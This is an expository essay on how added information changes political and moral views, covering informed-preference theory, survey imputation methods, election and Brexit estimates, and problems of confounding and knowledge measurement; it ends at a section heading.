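# How added information changes people's political and moral views

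## What does it mean to ask what people would think if they knew more?

People base their political and moral views partly on what they believe to be true, and they sometimes change those views when they learn more. Political scientists and psychologists have measured such changes for several decades, usually to find out how much public opinion depends on ignorance and which way it would move if people knew more. The view a person would hold if better informed is called her informed preference, or sometimes her enlightened preference.

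Foreign aid is a convenient example because most Americans greatly overestimate its share of the federal budget. In February 2025 KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, asked 1,322 adults what that share was. The true share is about 1%, but the average answer was 26%, and 86% of the sample guessed too high. At first 58% said the country had been spending too much on aid and 11% said too little. After KFF told everyone the true share, 34% said too much and 28% said too little.

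If someone thinks that aid takes a quarter of the budget and says that this is too much, we can't work out their informed preference by arithmetic alone. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Large Bipartisan Majorities Oppose Deep Cuts to Foreign Aid* (2025), a survey of 1,160 adults from the same month, a majority said that at least 10% of the budget should go to aid. Taken literally, these people want about ten times what the government spends. But people who hear the true figure mostly don't ask for a huge increase. *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) compiled decades of American surveys. Among respondents who first said "too much", most of those who changed their answer after hearing the true figure switched to "about right" rather than "too little", and in recent years a clear majority did not change their answer. Many people probably want less spent on aid than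 now and attach a loose number to that preference.

People with the same mistaken belief don't all have the same informed preference. In 2025, among people who first said spending on aid was "too much", 62% of Republicans still said so after hearing the 1% figure for aid's share of the budget, compared with 34% of Democrats. People's views might change again if they also knew what the aid buys and how well it works.

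### Informed preference and extrapolation

Political theorists took up the idea to identify when a person's opinions conflict with her interests. Marx and Burke thought an observer could identify a group's interests without consulting its members. Rousseau thought interests were inseparable from what people say they want. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus 2003) describes a position between the two, in which a person's interests are whatever she would want if fully informed. Althaus quotes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who in 1983 set the standard at perfect information, "including the knowledge they would have in retrospect" if people could first live out the consequences of each choice. He cites Robert Dahl, another theorist of democracy, for the same view.

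Nobody can meet Mansbridge's standard, and other versions require even more. Her later essay *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* adds information about the other people whom a decision involves. In *The Waters of Casablanca*, Luskin and Sood (2018) describe "authentic preferences" as the ones a person would have with unlimited information and unlimited opportunity and ability to process it. A citizen given more facts may reach a different view with her current ability to process them than she would with much greater ability, and a study that only supplies facts can at most reveal the view she would reach with her current ability.

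Philosophers have used full information to define what is rational to want, or what is good for someone. Richard Brandt, whom Murphy (1999) quotes, called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, confrontation with the relevant facts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a person A and an idealised version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons without error. He defines what is good for A as what A+ would want A to want if A+ had to take A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton has A+ imagine taking A's place because A+ already knows everything and has no use for more information, while A may need it badly.

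These accounts concern what a particular person would want if she knew more, given her own makeup, so her informed preferences need not be admirable or match what experts want. Railton accepts that some people might have objective interests in things that others find repulsive.

The word "extrapolation" comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an extremely powerful artificial intelligence. His answer was the wish that humankind would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. He explains the "knew more" clause with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. If Fred knew that, he would predictably ask for box B, so in one good sense he already wants box B.

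Fred's case is easy because only one simple fact separates him from his better-informed self. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by distance. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need extended education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, her present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. A respondent who stops answering "too much" after hearing the 1% figure has covered a short distance. Someone who would change her mind only after a year of reading development economics is at medium distance, and that kind of change is much harder to observe.

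An informed extrapolation is an estimate of what people would want if they had much more information than any study has given them. Railton suggests how one might justify such an estimate. A large change in belief can happen through a series of small ones, and we often have a fair idea of how a small change in belief would alter a desire. If the order of the changes makes no difference, we might be able to use what we know about the small steps to work out what A+ would want. Railton calls that condition a big "if". If the order does matter, a person would have several informed preferences, depending on what she learned first. Yudkowsky calls this sort of unpredictability "spread".

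### What counts as more information

"Knowing more" can mean having more general knowledge of politics, such as who the Speaker of the House is, which party holds the Senate, and what the courts may do. Researchers test people on these items because someone who knows them usually knows a good deal else. But someone with general knowledge may still not know the fact that bears on a given policy. Goldberg and Woodworth report that Americans with a college degree typically estimate foreign aid at 10% to 15% of the budget, while those without one estimate 23% to 25%. The graduates' estimates are closer, but still at least ten times too high.

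A single policy-specific fact, such as the 1% figure, can therefore have effects that a test of general knowledge misses. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that ignorance of particular facts led many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise have held, and that measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture this effect.

Arguments are different again, because a person can learn one without learning anything new about the world. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a woman who wants to raise average wellbeing, but who would switch to raising the total if she learned of the counterintuitive implications of her aim. She lacks an understanding of her own principle. The essay also describes a man who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives, but who is inclined to buy a grand piano with the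 money. He would donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. It isn't obvious whether he lacks information at all, though Railton's A+, whose knowledge is vivid as well as complete, would have whatever he lacks. Cases like these may matter more for moral questions than budget figures do.

Surveys can also supply arguments, though each respondent to the February survey read them alone. For that survey, covered in full in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Foreign Aid* (2025), experts checked that the briefings were accurate and balanced and that respondents saw the strongest arguments in circulation.

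Discussion exposes people to facts and arguments, but also to other people's experiences, their approval or irritation, and the wish to get along with them. If opinions change after a discussion, any of these could be the cause, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of information. Yudkowsky's proposal deliberately includes these social influences. He wanted the extrapolation to reflect how people affect one another, rather than who someone would become while deciding "alone in a padded cell".

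### Three research designs

Imputation needs only an ordinary survey. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) sets out the steps. Researchers record each respondent's opinions and background, including such things as age, income, race, education, religion and party, and give a short test of political knowledge. They fit a statistical model that predicts the opinion from the test score and the background together. Then they raise everyone's score to the maximum, keep the background the same, and take the model's new prediction for each person. The average of these predictions is the "fully informed" opinion of the public. Researchers deliberately do not hold other attitudes fixed, since more knowledge might change those as well.

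The researcher compares people who know a lot with otherwise similar people who know less, and has to assume that the second group would think like the first if it knew as much. No respondent is given new information. Goldberg and Woodworth's data allow a rough version of this comparison, using a single fact instead of a test score. In their model, about 63% of people who think aid is 60% of the budget say that the country spends too much on it, against 36% of those who think it is 1%. When KFF told people the actual figure, 34% said that the country spends too much. The match is encouraging, but it could be luck, because the model pools surveys from many different years.

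Some experiments actually change what people know. The experimenters tell a randomly chosen part of the sample a fact, tell the rest nothing, and compare the two groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in background, values and prior beliefs, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the fact or from how the experimenters presented it. Gilens ran such experiments alongside his analysis of ordinary surveys.

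KFF's poll had no such comparison group. The same people answered before and after hearing the figure, and some may have changed their answer because the second question seemed to invite it. (In the surveys that Goldberg and Woodworth use, respondents are then asked outright whether they would revise their view.) Others may have kept their first answer to be consistent. The 24-point fall in "too much" is therefore good evidence that the fact matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters.

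The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which gives people far more than one fact. The organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefings, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants keep their backgrounds and most of their commitments, but nearly everything else about their situation changes at once, including what they have read, which arguments they have heard, how much attention they are paying and who is in the room. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, objects that even this does not make people fully informed. Well-informed citizens have background knowledge and ways of thinking that shape how they take in new information, and a couple of days is too short to acquire either. An imputation model is meant to capture that long-term difference, but researchers who use one never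 observe anyone change.

### Gross and net change

Suppose 100 people answer a question before and after they learn something. Twelve move from opposition to support, and three move from support to opposition. Fifteen people have changed their minds, so the gross change is 15 in 100. But the net change is only a 9-point rise in support, because the three moves to opposition cancel out three of the moves to support.

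The same distinction applies to answers on a scale. Let *d* be how far a person moves, positive in one direction and negative in the other. Net change is the average of *d* across everyone, and gross change is the average of its absolute value, |*d*|. Gross change is never smaller than net change and can be much larger. If eight people in the example had moved each way, sixteen would have changed their minds, but the overall figure would have stayed the same.

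Someone who wants to know how a better-informed public would vote in a referendum needs the net figure. The gross figure matters for judging whether a person's present opinion is a good guide to what she would want if she knew more. Aggregate opinion can look stable even when many people would hold noticeably different views if they were better informed.

How much cancels depends on the kind of error. Luskin and Sood expect the errors of people who know next to nothing about a policy to be fairly symmetric, with some opposing what they "should" favour and others doing the reverse. A shared false belief is likelier to push most people the same way. Foreign aid looks like the second case, since nearly everyone errs upward, and the net change is correspondingly large. At least 24 of every 100 people in KFF's sample must have changed their answer. (Luskin and Sood would not call all of them misinformed.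 They keep that word for confident beliefs, and a person who supplies a "best guess" for an interviewer may have had no belief about the budget until that moment.)

The designs also differ in whether they can measure net change, gross change or both. An experiment that asks each person once can measure only net change, because nobody answers both with and without the fact. A deliberative poll follows the same people, so it can measure both, although its gross figure includes some people who would have answered differently the second time anyway. Imputation predicts a shift for each respondent. In Althaus's estimates, which Ahlstrom-Vij reports, those shifts average 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 for the public as a whole.

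## How is fully informed opinion estimated from surveys?

Pollsters routinely ask people about policies that many of them know little about. In 1992 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, tested respondents on basic political facts. According to Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), nearly nine in ten could identify Dan Quayle as the vice president, but only a quarter could identify Tom Foley as Speaker of the House. Six in ten knew that the Supreme Court decides whether laws are constitutional. About half could say that the Republicans wanted to cut government services more than the Democrats did, which Althaus notes is about as many as would have been right by guessing at random.

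This ignorance might matter less than it seems, because people can use shortcuts. The political scientist Samuel Popkin gave the example of President Gerald Ford, who once tried to eat a tamale without taking off the corn husk. Popkin thought voters could easily judge how well a politician would relate to their problems by how familiar he was with their culture. Bartels writes in *How smart is the American voter?* that neither he nor Popkin has any idea whether Mexican Americans would have been right to conclude from the tamale that Ford would relate poorly to their problems.

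In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that the public's collective preferences are stable and sensible even though many individuals answer erratically, because random errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Imputation tests both ideas. If shortcuts worked well, people who know little would hold much the same opinions as knowledgeable people from similar backgrounds. If mistakes cancelled out, the two groups' opinions would differ, but raising everyone's knowledge would barely change overall support for a policy.

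### Scoring knowledge

Most of the tests researchers use derive from the work of Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who published *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* in 1996. They wanted to measure general familiarity with the institutions of government, the main issues of the day, and the parties and politicians. They also held that the choices a person would make if she were fully informed about the consequences show her real interests, so they thought test scores were relevant to how well democracy represents people.

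Their long test has twenty questions, but Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, reports their finding that tests of as few as five perform about as well. The mix of topics doesn't matter much either, because people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about the others. Scores are higher among people who are white, older, male and well educated. The best-informed people are therefore an unrepresentative sample of the public, which causes most of the problems that imputation tries to deal with.

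A "fully informed" person is usually someone with the top score on a survey's political knowledge test, which can be a modest standard. In the British survey used in *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023), 26% of respondents got the top score. The American data used in *Do we live in a 'Post-Truth' era?* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2021) had only four knowledge questions, about the majority party in the House, the Speaker, the vice president and the Chief Justice. Only 12% of respondents got the top score. Ahlstrom-Vij worried that critics would find this standard unreasonably high, so he counted everyone at or above the 75th percentile as fully informed.

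An imputed opinion is therefore an estimate of what the public would think if everyone knew as much about politics as its better-informed members do. The philosophers' versions of full information require far more.

### The equation

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used a logistic model, which for each policy question has this form:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *bK* + Σ *c*ⱼ*D*ⱼ + Σ *g*ⱼ(*K* × *D*ⱼ)

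Here *p* is the probability that a respondent favours the policy, *K* is her knowledge score, and each *D*ⱼ is one of her background traits, such as age, income, education, race, religion, party or region. The sums run over all the traits. The researcher estimates *a*, *b*, the *c*'s and the *g*'s from the survey.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of favouring the policy. It can take any value, and each value converts to a probability between 0 and 1, so the equation never predicts an impossible probability. The same rise in knowledge also changes the predicted probability by more percentage points for a person near 50% than for someone almost certain to say yes or no.

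The products *K* × *D*ⱼ, called interaction terms, allow the effect of knowledge on the log odds to differ in size or direction between groups, such as women and men or rich and poor. Without them, that effect would be *b* for everyone.

After fitting the equation to people's actual answers, Althaus raises each person's *K* to the maximum score, including where *K* is multiplied by a *D*, and leaves the *D*'s unchanged. He then averages the opinions the equation predicts. This average is the estimate of fully informed opinion, and the information effect is the difference between it and the opinion in the original survey.

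This procedure predicts what each person would think if they were well informed but otherwise had the same traits, rather than giving everyone the views of the typical well-informed person. A poor woman from a rural area who scores badly gets the prediction for a poor woman from a rural area who scores well. There may be few or no such high-scoring women in the survey, in which case the prediction relies on patterns among people who resemble her only in some respects. How much a model relies on such patterns depends on how many traits it includes and how many people are in the sample. One of Ahlstrom-Vij's models, discussed below under the Brexit referendum, estimates 67 numbers from the answers of 1,467 people and has no interaction terms.

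### A worked example

In a hypothetical public of 100 people, half are in group A and half are in group B. The groups could be two regions or two income brackets. Most people in group B are well informed, and most in group A are not.

| | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 people, 70% in favour | 40 people, 40% in favour |
| Group B | 40 people, 30% in favour | 10 people, 60% in favour |

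An ordinary poll finds 7 informed and 16 uninformed supporters in group A, and 12 informed and 6 uninformed supporters in group B, so observed support is 41%. Counting only the 50 informed people gives 7 + 12 supporters, or 38%. Imputation applies the 70% support among group A's informed members to all 50 members of that group, and the 30% support among group B's informed members to all 50 members of theirs. The estimate is then 35 + 15 supporters, or 50%.

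Polling only informed people therefore lowers estimated support by three points, while imputation raises it by nine. The poll gives a lower estimate because 40 of its 50 respondents belong to group B, whose informed members mostly oppose the policy, even though group A makes up half of the public. Imputation keeps the two groups at their true sizes. It raises estimated support by 30 points among the 40 uninformed people in group A and lowers it by 30 points among the 10 in group B, so overall support rises.

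Some pollsters come close to counting only informed people by wording a question so that many people answer "don't know" and then dropping those people from the results. Althaus, quoted by Ahlstrom-Vij, objects that the people dropped come mostly from certain social groups, and that those who remain may have different needs and values.

In this example, the interaction terms let the effect of knowledge differ between the groups. If we code group A as 0 and group B as 1, the fitted equation has *b* = 1.25 and *g* = −2.51, so knowledge raises the log odds of support by 1.25 in group A and lowers them by about as much in group B. Without the interaction, the equation has a single effect of knowledge for both groups, and the best fit to these numbers is exactly zero. The "fully informed" estimate would then be 41%, the same as the observed figure, even though half of these people would be 30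 points more or less likely to support the policy if they knew more.

Across all 100 people, the predicted gross change is 15 points and the net change is 9.

### Forty-five policy questions

Althaus applied the method to 45 policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. On average, fully informed opinion differed from surveyed opinion by about 7 percentage points. On 9 of the questions, the most popular answer under fully informed opinion was different from the most popular answer in the survey.

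Some of those 7 points must be sampling error, because averaging the sizes of the shifts without regard to direction makes errors add to the total instead of cancelling out. But the shifts varied a good deal from question to question, and the largest are hard to explain by chance.

One of the large shifts concerned a law requiring a married woman to notify her husband before having an abortion. In the survey, 65.5% of respondents favoured it. Estimated fully informed support was about 51%, a drop roughly twice the average shift. Support fell from 61% to 41% among women and from 71% to 63% among men.

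In the original poll, the public backed the law by almost two to one, and women and men broadly agreed about it. In the imputed version, the public splits nearly evenly, most women oppose the law, and the gap between the sexes grows from 10 points to 22. A model without interaction terms could not have properly captured this, because the effect of knowledge on the log odds would have had to be the same for women and men.

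Women may move so much further because knowledgeable women are better at seeing how a notification law could affect women like them. This explanation reflects Althaus's general concern about whether people know enough to form preferences that fit their own needs, wants and values. I find it plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. The knowledge test covered topics such as the Speaker and the Supreme Court, and nobody in the study learned anything about abortion law. Knowledgeable women may also differ from other women in ways the survey did not record.

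In Althaus's 1998 estimates, whether fully informed opinion was more progressive or more conservative than surveyed opinion depended on the issue. It was more progressive on social policy, as in the abortion case, and more conservative on how large and powerful the federal government should be.

### The 2003 book

Althaus extends this analysis in the book. He concludes that surveys sometimes reflect something like the will of the people but often don't, and he blames the public's low and uneven knowledge more than any fault in pollsters' methods.

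The average shifts mentioned earlier, 6.5 points for the public and 12.8 for individuals, come from this book. About half of the predicted individual movement therefore cancels out when opinions are combined. Page and Shapiro were partly right, because aggregation removes a lot of error, but enough remains that the correction changes the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance.

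When the model lowers a woman's probability of favouring the notification law from 61% to 41%, she wouldn't necessarily change her mind, but at least 20 of 100 women like her would have to switch from support to opposition. More would switch if some also moved the other way, but the model can't detect this because it treats everyone with the same background and score alike. The individual figure of 12.8 points is therefore a minimum for how much individual opinion would change, if Althaus's estimates are otherwise right.

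The individual shifts are surprisingly similar across topics. Ahlstrom-Vij lists the averages:

| Topic | Average individual shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fiscal policy | 15.7 |
| Abortion | 14.6 |
| Welfare | 14.1 |
| Environment | 13.9 |
| Health care | 13.8 |
| Gay rights | 12.3 |
| Equality | 12.1 |

In these estimates, knowledge changes opinions about abortion nearly as much as opinions about taxes and spending. One might have expected a much larger gap, since there is a lot to know about taxes and spending, while people seem to start from fixed values on abortion.

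The shifts are larger for people who left high school early, the poor and people in rural areas than for graduates, the affluent and people in cities and suburbs. This difference is partly a result of the method, because people with low knowledge scores start further from the maximum.

### Social policy and "morality issues"

The book seems to contradict the 1998 article on moral questions. In the passage Ahlstrom-Vij quotes, fully informed opinion is "more conservative on morality issues". The article found it more progressive on social policy, including on a question about abortion.

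Most of the conflict between the article and the book comes from how they label their questions. The article uses broad groups, such as "social policy", while the book separates social issues, equal rights issues and morality issues. Like the article, the book finds that informed opinion is less conservative on social issues and equal rights. It also includes a set of questions under "morality" on which informed opinion is more conservative.

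The book uses "morality" much more narrowly than a philosopher would. It puts welfare and equal rights under other headings, although whether the state should support the poor and whether gay people should have the same rights as everyone else are also moral questions. On the husband-notification law, the estimate is that better-informed Americans would be much less conservative, so the phrase does not imply that they would be more conservative about abortion.

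I would not put much weight on any claim that knowledge generally makes people's moral views more liberal or more conservative. The result depends on which questions a researcher counts as moral and on what those questions meant to Americans when they were surveyed. A well-informed public today could answer a question about changing family life, for example, quite differently.

### Votes in elections

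*Uninformed Votes* (Bartels, 1996) applies the same method to votes in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed, whereas Althaus used a test.

Bartels found that an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten points, on average, from the fully informed probability. Again, much of this difference cancelled out in the aggregate, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have done with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. This is evidence against both of the hopeful ideas at the start of this section, that shortcuts make uninformed people vote like informed ones and that the differences fully cancel out. However, the actual winner would still have won in all six elections.

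It may look odd that informed voters lean slightly towards the Republicans when informed opinion is more progressive on social policy. But informed opinion is also more conservative about the reach of government, and a voter has to choose between two packages that each contain both kinds of policy. Large shifts on particular issues can add up to a small shift in the vote. (The two studies also cover different years, so I wouldn't lean on this explanation too heavily.)

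When more parties are on the ballot, voters have more parties to switch between. Kasper Hansen modelled two Danish elections with six main parties. In one, the Conservatives would have had almost twice as much support if voters had known twice as much, but the same coalition would still have taken office. In Henrik Oscarsson's simulations of six Swedish elections, full information would probably have changed two of the outcomes, and right-wing parties gained an average of 2.7 points. André Blais and colleagues found a likely change in one of six Canadian elections. Yosef Bhatti modelled European Parliament elections in three countries. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that in these models a social democratic party lost more than ten points and a liberal party gained more than ten.

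Across these studies, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen see no sign that informed voters consistently prefer any ideology or type of party. Based on the typical size of information effects in elections, they suggest treating those above about 3 points as substantial.

More recent American estimates for the presidential vote are mostly below that. Ahlstrom-Vij modelled six questions in each presidential election year from 2004 to 2016. In 2008, the Republican candidate would have had about 2.5 points more support with a fully informed public, though this estimate was barely statistically significant. In the other three years, the difference was half a point or less.

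He also found that the information effects on immigration, gun laws and same-sex adoption shrank towards zero over the period. He takes this as evidence for the popular claim that politics has entered a "post-truth" era, in which facts influence people's preferences less.

Some of this decline is to be expected simply because the share of respondents who counted as fully informed rose from 11% in 2004 to 47% in 2016. The imputation changes the predictions only for people below the threshold, whose share of the sample fell from 89% to 53%. If knowledge had made the same difference to each of them throughout, the effect on the public as a whole would still have fallen by about 40%.

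Ahlstrom-Vij considers whether rising knowledge could explain his results. He replies that people above the threshold are still far from knowing everything, so if they were using facts, learning more should still change their views. That may be true, but his model never raises anyone's knowledge beyond the threshold, so it can't measure the effect of learning more. I think there is reasonable evidence that the information effect declined on these three issues, but only weak evidence that people had stopped caring about facts.

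### The Brexit referendum

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union. This referendum suits imputation well because it had only two options and was close enough that a shift of a few points could have changed the result.

Ahlstrom-Vij used the British Election Study's 2017 face-to-face survey, which asked 2,194 people how they had voted and gave them six knowledge questions. He dropped two of the questions because they were too easy to show who knew more. Among the respondents he could use, 49.4% said they had voted Remain. When he set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, the estimated share rose to 54.5%.

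That model assumes that every informed person votes. He fitted another in which people could abstain. In this model, the share for Remain was 55%, and turnout among the respondents rose from 87% to 93%.

He also tried different sets of background traits, and later studies changed more than the traits. All of the estimates show a shift towards Remain, ranging from 2.5 points to more than 10.

| Study | Held constant | Shift to Remain (points) |
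|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), 2017 survey | Background, party, union membership | 5.1 |
| Same | Background only | 6.3 |
| Same | Background, party, union membership, authoritarian attitudes | 2.5 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), 2017 survey | Background and party | 9.7 |
| Same | Background only | 10.6 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), 2019 survey | Gender, age, income, ethnicity, education | 4.3 |

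The lowest estimate comes from the model that holds authoritarian attitudes fixed. The survey measured these attitudes by asking whether people agreed that young people lack respect for traditional British values, that the death penalty is right for some crimes, and that lawbreakers deserve stiffer sentences. People who agreed were much more likely to vote Leave. If learning about politics makes people less authoritarian, and they vote Remain as a result, this model misses part of knowledge's effect. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave these attitudes out for that reason. But if authoritarian attitudes make people both less likely to learn about politics and more likely to vote Leave, the model that includes them is better and the effect of knowledge is small.

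Holding party constant raises the same problem. Althaus does so, and Ahlstrom-Vij defends that choice, arguing that party is a central part of a person's political self. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen think knowledge affects which party people support, because people may choose differently once they know where the parties stand. But including party changes their estimate by less than a point.

Their estimates are about twice as large as those in the 2022 paper, although both use the same survey. They made several changes at once. They filled in missing answers statistically instead of dropping people with incomplete responses, weighted the sample to match the population, and compared their results with the official referendum result, which was 1.3 points less favourable to Remain than the earlier sample. They also divided respondents into those who had answered every knowledge question correctly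 and everyone else, whereas the earlier model used a continuous score.

They also gave extra weight to people whose knowledge was unusual for someone with their background. In the worked example above, a member of group A has a one-in-five chance of being informed, so each of the ten informed members would count five times. A member of group B has a four-in-five chance, so each of the forty informed members would count 1.25 times. Each group's informed members then have a total weight of 50, and average support among the informed becomes 50% instead of 38%. This matches the imputed figure without using an interaction term.

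It isn't clear which of these changes did most to double the estimate, but a researcher's reasonable choices can move it by more than the 3 points that count as a substantial effect. I trust the direction of the effect, at least as a description of how informed and less informed people with similar backgrounds voted, but I don't trust its size to within five points. The six rows aren't six independent confirmations, since five of them use the same survey. Both surveys also measured people's knowledge after the vote.

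The extra weights also correct only for the traits used to calculate them, here gender, age, income and education. Two voters who match on all four can still differ in their interest in politics or trust in experts, and either could affect both what they know and how they vote.

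## Does knowledge cause the differences that surveys show?

People who do well on political knowledge tests usually find politics interesting. Many also have good memories, enjoy arguments or have friends who talk about the news. Any of these could influence what they think about immigration or taxes, and election surveys record few of them. When a researcher uses the views of high scorers to predict what a low scorer with the same background would think if he knew more, the prediction may also reflect the high scorers' quite different interests and friends. He wouldn't necessarily acquire those by learning more about politics.

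In statistics, a trait that affects both what people know and what they think is a confounder. If the survey doesn't record the trait, its effect on opinion shows up in the model as an effect of knowledge.

### A false information effect

Suppose that a survey covers 100 people with the same age, income, education and party. Half of them trust experts and half don't, but the survey didn't measure this. People who trust experts tend to support a certain policy that experts support, and they also tend to follow the news. Suppose also that learning more about politics doesn't change anyone's view of this policy.

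| | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts experts | 40 people, 70% in favour | 10 people, 70% in favour |
| Distrusts experts | 10 people, 30% in favour | 40 people, 30% in favour |

Half of the 100 people support the policy: 62% of the informed (28 + 3 of 50) and 38% of the uninformed (7 + 12 of 50). Everyone has the same recorded background, so imputation raises each uninformed person's probability of support from 38% to 62%. Estimated support in a "fully informed" public is then 62%, which gives an information effect of 12 points even though the true effect is zero.

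Trusting experts raises support by 40 points, and trust is 60 points more common among informed people than uninformed people (80% against 20%). Together these produce a false gap of 24 points between the two groups (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). Only half of the public is uninformed, so the effect on the public as a whole is 12 points.

An omitted trait can also hide a real effect. If learning lowered everyone's support by 24 points, 38% of both informed and uninformed people would be in favour, and imputation would show no effect.

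The same arithmetic shows roughly how strong a confounder would have to be. Althaus found an average shift of about 7 points in collective opinion. If half the public is uninformed, a single omitted trait could produce that shift if it changed support by 35 points and was 40 points more common among the informed. It would have to do this among people with the same education, income, party and other traits that the model already adjusts for. Few traits are likely to be that strong on their own, although several weaker ones could add up. A weaker confounder could produce a shift of 4 or 5 points, as in some of the Brexit estimates.

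### Which traits to hold fixed

Researchers can try to address this by recording more traits and holding them fixed, but if knowledge affects one of those traits, they will miss part of the effect of knowledge. This may have happened with authoritarian attitudes in the Brexit estimates.

Ahlstrom-Vij decides what a model should hold fixed by asking whose opinion it predicts. A model that holds nothing fixed gives everyone the same average shift, which doesn't show what any particular person would think if she were fully informed. He therefore wants to hold fixed her demographic background, along with things like party, religion and union membership that are central to her political self. But a model that held fixed her entire political self, including all her attitudes, would rule out any information effect by definition, since she couldn't learn something and change her mind.

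He bases his case for leaving out authoritarian attitudes on the work of Karen Stenner, who thinks that people are probably born with a predisposition to authoritarianism but that their environment influences whether it develops or stays dormant. Someone who learns a lot about politics early may never develop these attitudes.

He suggests averaging the results of several models when reasonable people disagree about what to include. For Brexit, that gives a shift of a little under 5 points. Averaging is a fair way to settle disagreement between models, but it doesn't correct for a confounder that all of them leave out.

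Researchers hold a trait fixed to keep the prediction about the same person and to remove confounding. These two aims can conflict, as they do with interest in politics. To remove confounding, a researcher should compare a bored low scorer with bored high scorers, but there are few bored high scorers, and they may be unusual in other ways. The low scorer would also probably have to become interested in politics to learn everything on the test.

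Whether to hold interest fixed therefore depends on which informed version of her we mean. Railton's A+ has the knowledge, however he got it, which suggests leaving her interest as it is. A version of her who had followed politics for twenty years would be more interested, and might also have different friends and habits. We can't use better statistics to decide which version has her informed preferences.

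### What a high score means

Arthur Lupia, a political scientist whom Ahlstrom-Vij quotes, asks how a randomly chosen citizen benefits from knowing the Chief Justice's name. He thinks tests of political knowledge reflect the outlook of a small set of academics, journalists and political insiders, who assume their questions are equally valuable to everyone else.

Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Lupia confuses testing people with educating them. People can vote well without knowing that the House of Commons has more than 100 members. But those who keep up with politics are likely to know it and others aren't, so the question helps to tell them apart. He compares this with medical diagnosis, where a sign can reveal a disease without being necessary or sufficient for it.

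Treating knowledge of the Chief Justice's name as a sign of something else is a good answer to the complaint about trivia, but it makes the causal problem worse. Knowing the name could be a sign of several things at once, such as useful political knowledge, a habit of reading the news and a politically minded family. Raising the knowledge score in the model raises all of these together, but teaching people the name probably wouldn't have the same effect.

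Another complaint is that the tests ignore what people learn from their own lives. Cramer and Toff, in *The Fact of Experience*, argue that research on political knowledge puts too much emphasis on facts, and they look instead at what citizens treat as relevant to understanding public affairs. Ahlstrom-Vij considers a similar objection about knowing what it is like to go hungry for days or to suffer racism. He answers that this kind of knowledge tends to go with income, race and other traits that the model holds fixed, so the imputed opinion still reflects it. That is only roughly true, because poor people who score well may have gone hungry less often than other poor people, and the imputed opinion would then reflect less experience of hunger.

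Whether a public appears to be growing more or less informed can also depend on which questions a survey asks. *Party Government and Political Information* reports that as the parties polarized in the United States, voters' ability to identify the candidates running to represent them in Congress fell by half, while their ability to rank the parties ideologically nearly doubled.

### Tests that favour some groups

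Some facts are more welcome to one party's supporters than to the other's. The American budget deficit fell from $255 billion to $22 billion during Bill Clinton's first term. In 1996, 39% of Democrats knew this, compared with 25% of Republicans. Scores on a test with many questions about such facts would partly measure which party people liked.

*A Gap in Our Understanding?* (Roush and Sood, 2022) collected 162,083 answers from 47 surveys to 187 questions about facts that one party's supporters should find less welcome than the other's. The average knowledge gap between the two groups was only about 6.5 points, and in roughly 30% of cases the group that should have found the fact unwelcome knew it better. Gaps were larger when the answer options were vague enough for people to interpret them in their own party's favour.

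Controlling for party accounts for differences between the parties' average knowledge scores, but not for differences within a party. Republicans who tell an interviewer that the deficit fell under Clinton may already be less loyal to their party. If so, a model that uses their opinions to predict what other Republicans would think if they knew more would show a shift towards the Democrats that learning didn't cause. Questions about who holds which office mostly avoid this problem, which is one advantage of asking about apparent trivia.

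Personality can affect scores too. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (Sturgis, Allum and Smith, 2007) describes an objection by Mondak and colleagues to tests that let people answer "don't know". Some people guess when they are unsure, while others admit that they don't know. On eight questions with four options each, someone who knows none of the answers will get two right on average by always guessing, but none by always answering "don't know". If one social group guesses more than another, the test will exaggerate their difference in knowledge.

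People who answer "don't know" rarely seem to know the answer. Roush and Sood cite an estimate by Luskin and Bullock that only about 3% of "don't know" answers conceal knowledge. But this doesn't correct the scores of people who guess correctly by luck.

### Knowledge or party cues?

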